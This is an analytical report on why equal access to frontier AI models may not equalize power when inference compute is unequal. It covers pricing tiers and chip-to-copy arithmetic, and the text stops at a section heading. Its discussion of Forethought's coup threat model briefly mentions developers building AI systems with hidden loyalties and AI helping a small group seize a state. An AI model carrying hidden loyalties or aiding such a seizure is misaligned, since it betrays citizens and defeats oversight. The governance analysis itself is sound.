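# Why equal access to AI models may not equalize power when inference compute differs

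## The claim and the terms it uses

A model-access mandate is a rule that requires an AI developer to let others use its most capable models. Some researchers favour such sharing as a check on political power, because they think nobody should have sole access to an AI system that could help them seize a government. This report examines the objection that a mandate gives people access to the model but doesn't redistribute the chips needed to run it, so people with equal rights to the same model may still get very different amounts of work out of it.

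Suppose a parliamentary audit office and a large AI company can both use the same model, but the office has a thousand AI chips and the company has a million. If each running instance of the model occupies eight chips (an invented figure that doesn't affect the comparison), the office can run 125 instances at once and the company 125,000. The office's AI lawyer is exactly as good as the company's. But work that takes all the company's instances a day would take the office's a thousand days, or nearly three years. Whether that difference matters depends on what the two are trying to do to each other, and most of the dispute is about that.

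### Why a model is cheap to copy and costly to run

A modern AI model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model good at its tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called *inference*, and *inference compute* is the computing power it uses. Developers measure and price input and output text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word. A *copy* is one running instance working on its own task, and many copies can run from the same weights. Since chips differ in power, analysts often convert a stock of them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. The thousand and the million above are best read as H100-equivalents.

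A model's weights are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger remarks that passing existing weights around is technically file-sharing, and that attempts to suppress file-sharing have a poor record. Training is very expensive, but that money is spent before the first copy exists, and giving a copy to the thousandth recipient adds almost nothing to the cost.

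Running the model takes chip time. To produce each token, the chips have to carry the text so far through the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Each copy of the model needs its own chip time for as long as it works. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on whether small models will catch up with large ones, notes that the largest systems now need several graphics processors to run even one copy. An economist would call the weights non-rival, since one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Chip time is rival, because the audit office cannot use an hour of it that the company is already using.

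People can use AI models without owning chips, by renting them or paying by the token. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* describes both routes for models whose weights are public. Users can run such a model themselves and pay for hardware, electricity and operations, or they can pay one of dozens of hosting companies to run it, generally at less than a tenth of the per-token price of the frontier models. Many people can therefore afford a modest amount of AI work. But the inference compute available to an actor without chips is limited by its budget and by how much the hosts have to sell. For the audit office, that may still be very little compared with the company's million chips.

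For these reasons, someone can have a right to a model without being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on what it takes to use a released model, includes the computing infrastructure needed to serve the weights among the conditions of access that release alone does not supply.

### The proposal to share capabilities

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case for sharing AI capabilities as a safeguard against a seizure of power. It considers AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It describes three ways such AI could help one person or a small group seize a state. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build systems with hidden loyalties.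 And a few people could gain *exclusive access* to a capability, meaning that no one else can use it. Sharing is chiefly a remedy for this third risk.

Exclusive access could come about without any plot. Few organizations develop frontier AI, and few people lead them. Once AI does AI research better than humans do, the leading project may extend its lead. Its executives, or officials with power over it, could then demand sole use of the newest systems, citing security or productivity. In *cut off*, the newsletter writer Leicht describes a more ordinary route to restricted access, taking Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a leading cybersecurity model, as a sign that economic and security constraints will soon limit who can use frontier AI.

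Daniel Filan discussed the reasoning behind the remedy with Davidson in August 2025, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. Filan asked why, if someone uses powerful AI to do harm, other people don't use powerful AI to stop them. Under exclusive access they can't, because their AI is not as good. Davidson agreed that this is the source of the asymmetry. He had earlier said that a head of state gains an advantage by controlling powerful AI and denying similarly powerful AI to opponents. Shared access would give opponents comparable AI. Auditors whose AI is as good as the developer's have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model. A legislature could use a strong forecasting system to estimate the risk of a coup, and ask a strong AI strategic adviser how to lower it.

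Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not want every capability made public, since some would be dangerous in the hands of terrorists or foreign adversaries. They grade the sharing by type of capability:

| Capability | Who should have it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military | No wide sharing | Several government bodies oversee development and deployment |
| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, especially in AI projects and the military; others later | Several parties monitor even defensive use |
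| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors, evaluation bodies such as AI safety institutes | No single team or small group of executives far ahead of the rest |
| Strategy, forecasting, persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise board members, employees, auditors, all political parties, foreign governments | Trusted outsiders get the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives |

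If a developer withholds a strategic capability even from trusted outsiders, those outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use through saved logs. The three also ask governments to require these measures of developers through procurement terms, regulation and legislation, which would turn a recommendation to share into a model-access mandate.

Most of the scheme is about who may use which capability. Compute comes up in two short passages in the appendix, which together contain the objection.

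In a passage on strategy, the appendix recommends rules against misuse, especially where a capability is not widely shared. It adds that the same holds if many people have access to the model but the inference compute needed for its best performance is highly concentrated, which covers the case of the audit office and the company. The rules Forethought proposes may help in that case, but they govern conduct and would not move any compute from the company to the office. Under these rules, AI systems should comply with the law and with an organization's own processes and, if possible, follow only orders that fit the institution's official purpose. Defensive uses should come first, with several independent parties watching.

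The other passage, on AI research, sets a stronger requirement. No team or small group of executives should have significantly stronger AI research capabilities than anyone else, "either via access to better models or access to more compute". Taken literally, this requires rough equality in compute as well as in models. The appendix doesn't quantify "significantly" or explain how to achieve this equality, though it does suggest requiring more people to sign off on compute-heavy projects. Meeting the requirement inside one company is easy to picture, since management could give the auditors a share of the same chips that the executives' team uses. It is much harder to see what would satisfy it between a company with a million chips and an outside institute with a thousand.

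### The objection in five premises

The philosopher Toby Ord had published an early form of the objection shortly before, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). For a while a dollar a day had bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance, much as the President and the poorest consumer drink the same Coca-Cola. Ord argued that this was ending, because newer models give better answers when they spend more compute on a question, and OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version that used the most. Ord was writing about users and the answers they get. Extended to contests for power, the argument runs as follows:

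1. Power in a contest depends on the quality and the amount of AI work that each side commands.
2. A model-access mandate equalizes at most the quality of each copy.
3. The amount of AI work depends on inference compute.
4. Control of inference compute is unequal and will stay so.
5. The remaining inequality is large enough to defeat the purpose of the mandate.

Premises 2 and 3 are the safest. Forethought traces the power of future AI systems to their being numerous, fast and skilled. Sharing a model gives everyone the skill, but number and speed depend on chips, and a fixed stock of chips can run either many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. The words "at most" in premise 2 allow for Ord's point. If extra compute improves the answers themselves, two holders of the same model with different amounts of compute will not get the same quality from it either. Premise 2 would be false of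 a mandate that included a guaranteed quota of tokens, but such a mandate would share out compute as well as a model.

On premise 3, *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on unequal access to AI agents, including unequal numbers of them, notes that inference costs far less than training but becomes expensive as tasks grow more complex and use more tokens. It also lists engineering capacity and implementation expertise, alongside compute, as inputs that favour actors with more resources. Two actors with equal chips could therefore still do unequal amounts of useful work, so premise 3 needs the qualification that other inputs matter too, though this hardly helps the mandate.

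One can dispute how much weight Premise 1 gives to amount. A thousand times as many copies may produce far more software but only slightly better advice on whether to call an election. Even Forethought notes that additional copies seem to help less with strategy and persuasion than with technological research. An opponent of the objection can accept that amount matters somewhat but deny that it matters much in the contests that decide who governs.

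Premise 4 combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and the forecast is the weaker part. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, supports the forecast by pointing to high fixed costs, which favour firms that can fund large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Compute also helps to sustain the advantage because it yields better models, which attract customers, whose money buys the next generation of data centers. The study's example is academic research, where scientists may be formally free to investigate frontier systems but lack the resources to do so. Against the forecast, Gretzinger argues that inference is not compute-intensive enough to require concentration, and that a network of scattered participants could serve a model together. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*,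 a forum post, adds that even if a handful of firms develop all the models, they might license them to many companies that run them on their own servers.

These replies are more direct evidence that many people could run a good model than that they could run as much of it as the largest owner does. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), which studies llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own machine, concludes that local inference raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising the ceiling. Premise 4 is about the gap between the floor and the ceiling, which a higher floor narrows only if the ceiling doesn't rise as fast.

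Premise 5 is the most contested, partly for empirical reasons. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that returns to scale diminish, so models trained or run on limited resources could come to perform nearly as well as the best. *Agentic Inequality* likewise allows that a good-enough tier may serve for most everyday uses where the gains from extra spending taper off. If either point holds for the tasks that matter in a struggle for power, a thousandfold gap in chips might produce only a small gap in results. Ord's observation points the other way for at least some work, because a hard, deep problem in mathematics may be worth a thousand times the usual compute, while a more intuitive question is not.

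The other difficulty with premise 5 is that it refers to "the purpose of the mandate", while Forethought gives sharing two purposes, and sharing can achieve one without the other. It is meant to prevent exclusive access, and it is part of a wider effort to stop any small group from gaining an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Exclusive access ends as soon as the audit office can use the model at all, even on a single rack of chips, but an overwhelming advantage might remain. Someone who wants only to end exclusive access can therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the objection.

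## What equal access to a model can mean

Premise 2 of the objection is that a model-access mandate equalizes at most the quality of each copy. Whether a mandate does even that depends on what the law means by equal access, which could be any of four things:

- *Equal permission*: anyone may use the model, and the provider may not refuse customers because of who they are.
- *Equal terms*: every customer faces the same price and conditions for each token.
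- *Equal quality of service*: every customer gets the same version of the model at the same speed, with the same context length (how much text the model can take into account at once) and the same choice of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers).
- *Equal capacity*: every customer can get the same amount of use, measured for example in tokens per month.

For a customer who buys tokens from a provider, a short formula shows how these come apart. Let *B* be the customer's monthly budget, *p* the price per token, *L* the most tokens the provider lets this customer use in a month, and *S* the most that the provider's chips can supply to this customer. The customer's capacity *K* is the smallest of three numbers:

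*K* = min(*B*/*p*, *L*, *S*)

Equal permission requires only that *L* be above zero. Equal terms give everyone the same *p* and, on a strict reading, the same *L*. Equal quality of service gives everyone tokens of the same quality. A customer can have all of these and still have a small *B*. If *L* and *S* are too large to limit either of two customers with the same permission, price and quality, their capacity will be in proportion to their budgets.

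Equal terms can even prevent equal capacity. Suppose a rich customer and a poor one each want to spend their entire AI budget. They get the same number of tokens only if the poor customer pays less per token, someone adds to the poor customer's budget, or a limit stops the rich customer early.

Developers don't make all their models available to every customer. OpenAI's November 2026 price list for business customers includes a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, and a life-sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, that only approved customers can use. Even customers who are allowed to use a model may not be allowed to act through it on other companies' platforms. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how online platforms use technical blocks, terms of service and lawsuits to keep out AI systems that act for users. In Amazon's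 case against the AI search company Perplexity, they see an emerging legal standard that would require the platform's authorization as well as the user's. Requiring AI developers to provide equal access would not stop platforms from blocking these systems.

### Owning a tool and directing a workforce

In *Agentic Inequality*, revised in August 2026, Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond give the fullest argument for treating capacity as a separate matter. They write about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with considerable autonomy. They define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. They divide it into availability, quality and quantity.

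Availability means that someone can use at least one agent. Someone has to sell the agent where the user lives, the law there has to allow it, and the infrastructure to run it has to exist. The user also has to be able to afford it, work in a language it supports and know how to use it. Equal permission to use a model meets only a small part of these requirements. Sharp and colleagues add that a person with access to a model may still lack a working agent, because an agent also needs scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it use tools. Good scaffolding is complex and comes from only a few providers.

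An agent's quality, in this sense, includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, disposition and ability to use outside systems. An aggressive disposition might help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Agents can become more equal in one of these respects while remaining unequal in another. Cheaper inference may spread intelligence widely while the owners of databases and platforms still decide whose agents may connect to them. Equal agent quality is therefore broader than equal quality of service, which covers only what the model's provider controls.

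Quantity is the number of agents someone can run, and it corresponds closely to capacity. A user with more agents can try several approaches to a problem at once. Sharp and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much this helps. In some experiments extra agents helped most on the hardest tasks, while in others similar agents soon duplicated one another's work. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, particularly when they use different models or have different roles.

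Their central claim is that running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. A better tool helps a person get more done in an hour, but that person still has limited hours. Someone who delegates whole tasks can add agents without working longer. A second laptop does little for its owner, whereas a second hundred agents might do as much as the first hundred. Agents may also negotiate or bid against each other for the people they represent, so that one side's advantage is the other side's loss.

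How well the comparison to a workforce holds depends on how much supervision the agents need. Sharp and colleagues accept that results depend on oversight, on the user's knowledge of the field and on how well the agents fit into existing work. If a company's employees have to check every result, the number of employees will limit its use of agents before the supply of chips does. The argument is therefore stronger for the highly autonomous AI that Forethought has in mind than for agents that need constant checking. The argument is also mostly conceptual. The paper calls for measurements, since automated negotiation and delegation at scale are new and researchers have hardly measured their effects.

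Agents could also narrow existing divides. A consumer's agent could compare prices, point out deceptive offers and haggle. A public agent could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because of the paperwork, and agents could let a small firm run operations that used to take a large staff. Some studies within firms found that AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced workers, though Sharp and colleagues doubt that this result would hold for agents that run entire workflows. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

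People get most of these benefits from their first competent agent. Someone claiming a housing benefit needs one agent and would gain almost nothing from a thousand. The dangers described in the same paper, such as swarms of agents that run influence campaigns or swamp a public consultation, depend much more on how many agents someone can run. Sharing a model could therefore narrow many everyday inequalities but do much less about the contests for power that the objection concerns.

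### Five hard cases

Each case below meets at least one of the four notions, and in none do the parties have equal capacity.

| Case | Permission | Terms | Quality of service | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student and a bank pay one price per token | Equal | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
| A free user has a daily limit and a subscriber can buy more | Equal | Equal, if both face the same menu of plans | Often unequal | Unequal |
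| Anyone can download the weights | Equal | Equal for the weights, unequal for the chips | Equal only for those with enough chips | Unequal |
| A regulator has full access and a small budget | Equal | Equal | Equal | Unequal |
| A developer pays cost and others pay the list price | Equal | Unequal | Equal, if the developer uses the version it sells | Unequal |

The clearest case is a student and a bank that pay the same price for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the October 2026 documentation for what the company then called its most capable model, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Leaving input aside, a student with $20 a month can buy 400,000 output tokens, and a bank with $20 million a month can buy 400 billion. The bank will probably have higher limits too, because OpenAI raises them automatically as a customer spends more. The limit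 rises from a million tokens a minute on the lowest listed tier to 40 million on the highest, and the queue limit for batch work, which costs half as much, rises from 3 million tokens to 15 billion. Removing the tiers would not help the student, who would use up the whole month's budget in 24 seconds at the lowest per-minute limit.

Having the same choice of settings also doesn't mean that both users can afford the same ones. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort, and since OpenAI charges by the token, a user who chooses a higher level generally pays for more reasoning tokens. The student may have to settle for a lower level and get worse answers to hard questions, which illustrates Ord's point about inference. OpenAI also describes a setting called Ultra, which uses maximum reasoning and may run additional agents, so a customer who chooses it may be paying for both better answers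 and more agents.

If nobody could buy more than a free tier's daily limit, everyone would have the same allowance. The inequality comes from the paid plans above it. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT voice subscribers on its Plus plan up to three hours a day with a model called GPT-Live-1, those on the $100 Pro plan up to fifteen hours, and those on the $200 Pro plan unlimited use. Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI introduced its cheaper Go plan, and at that price the $100 plan gave subscribers five times the hours with the same model for five times the money.

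OpenAI now limits free users' text chats more by the quality of the model than by the number of messages. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as of December 2026, free users can send unlimited everyday messages, subject to safeguards against abuse. But GPT-5.6 Luna answers those messages. In the November rates for business customers, a million output tokens cost 30 credits from Luna and 1,250 from GPT-6 Astra. Evidently, a provider can afford to lift a message limit if the answering model is cheap enough. Donner observes in *Is Compute the New Airtime?* that two people using the same brand of AI may get different models, and different results, depending on how they pay. He compares them to mobile-phone users with prepaid data, who ration every use.

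Context length and speed also vary with payment. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a context of 27,000 tokens for the free plan's standard model, enough for about twelve pages of input. Customers who pay for GPT-6 Astra by the token get a context of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of which can be input. In October, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed a mode called Ultrafast on a $500 monthly plan but not on the $100 and $200 plans. According to Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*, as of November 2025, the number of messages a free user could send varied with demand, so free users could get fewer messages when demand was high.

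A user who runs a model from its published weights pays for chips instead of tokens. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The usual server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, which is slightly too little. The user therefore needs at least nine H100s, which in practice means two servers. One server is enough if it has eight of the later H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to about 336 gigabytes, which fits on five H100s, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

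Many people who may download such a model will therefore run a compressed version or a smaller relative of it, so they have neither equal quality of service nor equal capacity. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) regards open weights as one of the main routes to AI for poorer countries, because those countries can adapt smaller models to the hardware they have. But he writes that data centers in most countries lack the graphics processors for advanced inference, and that users there must usually choose between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending data to a provider abroad. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and only 30 of those countries offered graphics processors. Users elsewhere can still rent chips abroad, but they then depend on the foreign owner.

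Suppose the regulator wants GPT-6 Astra to read a million records of how a company has used its own AI, each 5,000 tokens long, and to write a 500-token note on each. At the list price, the reading costs $50,000 and the notes $25,000. A regulator with $1,000 a month would need more than six years to pay for this, or just over three at the half-price batch rate. Most governments can afford $75,000, so a legislature could easily solve the problem by giving the regulator more money. It becomes hard to solve when the regulator's work grows with the company's, because a company that runs a hundred times as many copies of the model may produce a hundred times as many records to read.

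Even a customer with enough money may not be able to buy as much use of a model as it needs. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on three standard tiers, with no cap for customers with negotiated arrangements. A customer that reaches its cap has to wait for the next month or obtain a higher limit. Anthropic describes all its limits as maximums and does not guarantee any minimum. If chips run short during an investigation, the regulator's full access does not entitle it to any particular amount of computing power. Only reserved capacity, which the owner must keep available for others, would do that.

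A developer that pays only the running cost of its model gets more tokens per dollar than an outsider who pays list price, by the ratio of list price to running cost. If running the model costs a third of the list price (an invented figure), a million dollars buys an outsider 20 billion output tokens and the developer 60 billion. But when customers would buy everything the chips can produce, the real cost of a token the developer uses itself is the revenue it gives up by not selling it. When the chips would otherwise stand idle, the developer gives up no sales and pays for little more than electricity. In both cases, the developer decides how to divide the chips between its own work and its customers.

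### What a mandate could enforce

Equal permission is the easiest form of equal access to enforce, because customers know when a provider turns them away and can complain. It also requires almost no compute. But it would weaken security, because developers would have to stop restricting their cybersecurity and biology models to approved customers. Forethought's proposal avoids this by grading access by capability, so it would not give all customers equal permission.

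To enforce equal terms, a law could require a public price list and forbid private deals, including the limits that large customers now negotiate individually. Making the developer pay the list price for its own use would achieve little, since the company would be paying itself. A law could instead cap the price at the cost of running the model. In the invented example, outsiders would then get three times as many tokens for their money, and the developer would lose the margin that helps pay for training new models.

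Equal quality of service requires more enforcement. An inspector could put the same questions to the model through a public account and an internal one, then compare the answers and the speed. The inspector would also have to find out whether the developer was keeping a newer version for itself. Faster service also costs more. OpenAI charges double for its Fast mode and normally six times the standard credit rate for Ultrafast, though these prices may overstate the extra chip time. Serving free users GPT-6 Astra instead of Luna would cost about forty times as much per output token at the November rates.

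A rule that concerns only the model can't give people equal capacity. The state would have to hand out tokens or money, make owners of chips reserve some for others, or limit what the largest users may consume. Sharp and colleagues discuss a modest version called universal basic agency, in which every citizen is entitled to agents good enough to be useful, even if other people have better agents or more of them. Giving each of 50 million people a million output tokens a month would cost $2.5 billion a month at GPT-6 Astra's list price. Together those people would have 125 times as many tokens as the bank in the example, but the bank would have 400,000 times as many as any one of them. Closing that gap would require a cap on the bank or a very large transfer of compute. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could constrain innovation and that redistributing compute could take it away from large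 projects that benefit society.

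## How many copies a stock of chips can run

The audit office and the company in the opening example gave each copy of the model eight chips to itself, which left them with 125 copies and 125,000. Providers don't run models that way. One set of chips can work on many copies at once, so both actors could run far more than that. How many more depends on four numbers:

copies = *N* × *s* × *T* / *v*

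An actor that has *N* chips and gives a share *s* of them to a task can keep *NsT*/*v* copies of a model running at once. Here *T* is the average number of tokens per second that each chip produces, counting idle time, and *v* is the number of tokens per second that each copy uses. The product *NsT* is the total number of tokens per second available for the task.

Suppose a chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each copy uses 50. The company puts 30% of its million chips on an internal project and uses the rest for customers and training. The project's 300,000 chips produce 300 million tokens per second, enough for 6 million copies. The audit office uses all of its thousand chips to examine the project. They produce a million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 copies. The company therefore has 300 times as many copies working on the project as the office has examining it.

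Suppose each task needs 100 times as many tokens, perhaps because the model has to try many approaches before one works. To finish in the same time, a copy must generate 5,000 tokens per second. The company can run 60,000 such copies and the office 200. The ratio is still 300 because *T* and *v* cancel out, provided both sides run the same model at the same speed on the same kind of chip. Under those conditions, premise 3 holds exactly, because the amount of AI work each side gets is proportional to the chips it assigns.

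### Why copies can share chips

To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its processors and then do about two arithmetic operations with each weight. Moving the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives formulas for the simplest case, in which one chip runs a small model on short texts. In this case, the time per token is the time to move the weights or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer.

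Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip reads roughly 3.6 terabytes per second from memory and does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at that precision. For each token a single copy generates, reading the weights takes about 4.4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. That copy would generate about 225 tokens per second and leave the processors idle more than 99% of the time.

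But every copy uses the same weights, so the chip can move them once for many copies. With up to about 280 copies, the chip can still finish the arithmetic in the 4.4 milliseconds it takes to move the weights. Each copy generates 225 tokens per second, as it would alone, and the chip's total output rises from 225 to more than 60,000 tokens per second. Erdil's formulas imply that adding copies beyond that point slows all of them down without raising the total.

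Large models working on long texts fall well short of this because each copy also needs its own memory. While a copy works, the chips store intermediate results for the text so far in a *KV cache*, so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Copies working on different texts can't share a cache, so the chips need room for every copy's cache and have to read through it for each token that copy generates.

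*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how many copies of a model could run on a specialized chip projected for 2027. The chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights at half a byte each would take up 5 terabytes, leaving about 11 for caches after some reserve. Dean calculates that this is enough for 440 copies working on texts of 20,000 tokens, so a thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second.

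The owner could instead spread each instance of the weights over ten chips and serve ten copies on each group. That would give 1,000 copies, each running at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be 1/440 as many, and total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. *T* therefore depends on *v*, and any figure for a chip's output applies only to the speed at which it was measured.

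Longer inputs also reduce the number of copies a stock of chips can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of all Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth as much. An auditor can therefore run far fewer copies on the same chips if each copy must process a long case file instead of short invoices.

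### Measured output per chip

DeepSeek has published figures for one day of its service in February 2025. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips in total, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That day it processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, The Decoder reports. That is about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, close to the illustrative 1,000. Each copy generated an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At 21 tokens per second, each chip was running about 51 copies, and the whole service about 93,000.

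With DeepSeek's figures in the formula, the company could run about 15 million copies and the audit office about 51,000, again a ratio of 300. The figures count only servers in use for inference, so they leave out those DeepSeek moved to research and training at night, when demand fell. An actor with no other use for its chips would also have to count the hours they sat idle.

The same chips could run far fewer copies if each copy worked faster and read more. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives results for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An H200 handles 1,388 tokens per second when each user gets 30 per second, 982 when each gets 50, and 249 when each gets 100. These rates appear to include input, since SemiAnalysis prices them per million total tokens. If so, only about a ninth of the 982 is output, which is enough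 for roughly two copies per chip at 50 tokens per second, instead of the illustrative twenty. The company's 6 million copies would shrink to about 650,000, and the office's 20,000 to about 2,200.

Tests with shorter inputs give higher figures. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens per second per eight-chip server, or about 2,800 per chip, with 2,000-token inputs. Even within one model family and chip generation, then, output ranges from about a hundred to nearly three thousand tokens per second per chip. An estimate of how many copies a stock of chips can run could easily be off by a factor of ten if it doesn't specify the speed and text length it assumes.

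The kind of chip can also change the ratio between two actors, because H100-equivalents are a fair measure of computing power but only a rough measure of how many copies the chips can run. An H100 and an H200 have the same computing power, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has more memory and moves data faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives only 74.2 tokens per second per H100 when each user gets 50 tokens per second, a thirteenth of the H200's rate. Some of that gap may come from the software used in the tests, and it narrows to about twofold when each chip runs at the speed that suits it best. If the office had a thousand H100s and the company's chips were H200s, the company's advantage at 50 tokens per second per user would be well above 300 to 1.

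### Who drops out

An actor with very few chips may be unable to run even one copy. In its own test, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, used 16 H100s to run one copy of DeepSeek R1, but only four of the newer GB300s. Nine H100s have enough memory for the weights, as the previous section calculated, but four don't, so someone with only four H100s can't run the full model on them.

An actor with enough memory to hold the model may still run it too slowly. The table shows how many copies each of four actors can run fast enough to finish a task in the time an ordinary task takes. It is based on the illustrative figures and a model that needs 16 chips, as in CoreWeave's test.

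| Chips given to the work | Ordinary tasks | Tasks needing 100 times the tokens | Tasks needing 10,000 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6,000,000 | 60,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 16 | 320 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner of 16 chips could still do one of the hardest tasks by taking about 31 times as long. That delay may be acceptable for a historical inquiry but not for a report that parliament needs before a vote. If tasks needed 100,000 times the usual tokens, the audit office would miss its deadlines too, while the company could still run 60 copies fast enough to finish on time.

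The row for 16 chips is also optimistic. DeepSeek's models use only some of their weights for each token, and Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that hosting such large models well takes several servers, each holding a subset of the weights. A small owner may also have too few requests to keep its chips busy, and Erdil's formulas imply that it then pays more per token. So the gap between the company and a very small actor is wider than their chip counts suggest. Small actors can avoid the memory limit by buying tokens from a provider, but they may then have to show the provider what they are working on.

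### Published estimates, and what they count

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents of inference compute. It calculated that GPT-5 could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day based on the chips' computing power, and about 20 trillion based on the number of ChatGPT messages. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 tokens per second per H100-equivalent.

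To convert OpenAI's token output into a number of workers, Epoch AI estimated the tokens in a human working day in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The second used software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

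Epoch AI compared this estimate with one from an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, OpenAI had enough compute for about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times fewer than 7 million, although Epoch AI wrote that the difference was around 500 times. The brain method gives a lower number because it assumes that an AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion operations per token, while a brain would use about 120 trillion in the time it takes to think a token.

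In the summary of his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean estimates that a fictional leading company could use 6% of its compute at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table lists fewer copies for the last quarter of that year, 600,000 at 430 tokens per second. He describes the section that yields the 6% as a best guess, not an informed forecast.

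His 600,000 copies and Epoch AI's 7 million workers look very different, yet they rest on nearly the same flow of tokens. Dean's copies would produce about 22 trillion tokens a day, against Epoch AI's 19 trillion. He counts very fast copies running at one moment, and Epoch AI counts human working days. Measured by human thinking speed, Dean's 600,000 copies would be about 93 million workers. (The models differ too. Dean's is much larger than Epoch AI's guess for GPT-5, and he gives it about twice as many H100-equivalents.)

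*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports a third estimate, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He estimated in 2024 that a developer could run "millions" of copies of a new model by switching the chips that had trained it to inference. He also estimated that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Millions of copies at that speed would do far more work than millions of workers in Epoch AI's sense.

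A copy that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That equals 18 workers if measured by human thinking speed, and between half a worker and five if measured by METR's software tasks, so the number of copies is not a number of employees. Both comparisons apply only to tasks that the model can do. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many things that current systems can't do with any amount of inference compute, so OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs. If the model can't tell whether a witness is lying, neither the company's 6 million copies nor the audit office's 20,000 can tell. The company's 300-to-1 advantage in copies therefore applies only to the work that the model can do.

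### When performance depends on inference

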